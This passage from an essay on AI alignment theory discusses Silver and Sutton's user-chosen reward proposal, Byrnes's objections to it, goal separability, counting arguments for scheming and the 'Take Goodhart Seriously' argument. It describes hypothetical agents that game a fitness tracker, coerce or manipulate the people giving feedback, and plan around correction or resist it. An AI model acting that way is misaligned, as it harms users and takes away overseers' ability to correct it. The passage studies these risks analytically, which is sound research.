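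Silver and Sutton suggest letting users choose the goal through a neural network that takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment and outputs a single reward. If the user asks to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The network is then fine-tuned on the user's satisfaction, so the system optimises measured signals at a lower level and user feedback at a higher one. Silver and Sutton add that one can treat the feedback as the agent's single overall reward, which the network helps it obtain. The agent may also have a world model that predicts these signals and the reward.

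In this proposal, the reward is still a separate input, and signals, feedback and a network design come from outside. The reward is not stable under learning, because it is meant to change as the user responds.

Byrnes objects that the proposal doesn't produce an agent that cares about people. An agent rewarded for steps on a fitness tracker could attach the tracker to a paint shaker, and a very capable one could force its user to exercise. Adding human feedback to the reward creates an incentive to coerce or manipulate the person who gives it. As for the two levels, he imagines a system that mixes 100 signals in whatever proportions the user's feedback favours. He argues that if every mixture is dangerous when a powerful agent maximises it, a clever method of choosing among them does not help.

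Byrnes worries that the feedback process is what Armstrong and colleagues call riggable, and their warning about changing a reward at run time applies directly. His claim that every mixture is dangerous is harder to establish. He supports it with examples and a challenge to write down a reward that he cannot exploit. Silver has suggested in an interview that an agent could notice people's distress and adjust its reward before doing much harm. This would work only if the feedback arrived in time and the agent could not or would not interfere with it. Byrnes agrees that developers can usually switch off present systems and correct the reward, but he expects this to stop working once an agent can anticipate the correction and plan around it.

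### Arguments about AI risk

The simplest counting argument for scheming is weaker if goals are not separable. It treats training as drawing a goal from a large pool, with little regard to what else the network has learned. If a network's goals grow out of the same data and features as its knowledge, some goals will be far more likely than others, and the size of the pool matters little. But this doesn't make scheming unlikely, because nobody has shown that the goals training favours are harmless. Carlsmith prefers a vaguer version of the argument, in which there seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming, so the possibility deserves substantial weight until someone explains why training would avoid it. Belrose and Pope think this version fails for the same reason as the simplest one.

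Other risk arguments do not depend on a goal slot. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that training does not produce a model that fully satisfies its objective, because the network may be too small to represent the best solution, the training data are limited, and the algorithm stops before it finds the best weights. The objective also fails to capture exactly what the developers want. They argue that strong optimisation can turn the resulting gap into behaviour opposed to the developers' intentions, and that highly capable agents would then tend to resist correction.

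The first step, that a model doesn't fully satisfy its objective, is easy to accept but proves little, since a single misclassified image is enough to establish it. The argument depends mostly on the claim that this gap becomes dangerous under strong optimisation, which Maier and colleagues call the plausible default. Gao and colleagues' experiments show such a gap widening in one setting, but none of the models resisted correction. This argument doesn't depend on whether goals and knowledge share representations. Byrnes's argument hardly depends on it either, since it requires only an agent that plans far ahead using learned estimates of reward and value.

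A model can understand human values in detail without adopting them. Even when understanding and reward rely on shared representations, the reward head can give those features positive or negative weight. Byrnes makes a similar point about planning agents, which can learn exactly what people feel and use that knowledge like any other fact. He is more optimistic about today's chatbots because pretraining gives them human habits as well as knowledge of those habits. That optimism depends on how much later training changes the habits, and he expects reinforcement learning to play a larger part in future systems.

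A separable goal would also make some safety measures easier. If developers found a system pursuing the wrong thing, they could replace the goal and keep the rest of the system. Dreamer 4 allows this within its fixed set of tasks, but MuZero and a chatbot trained by DPO would need more training.
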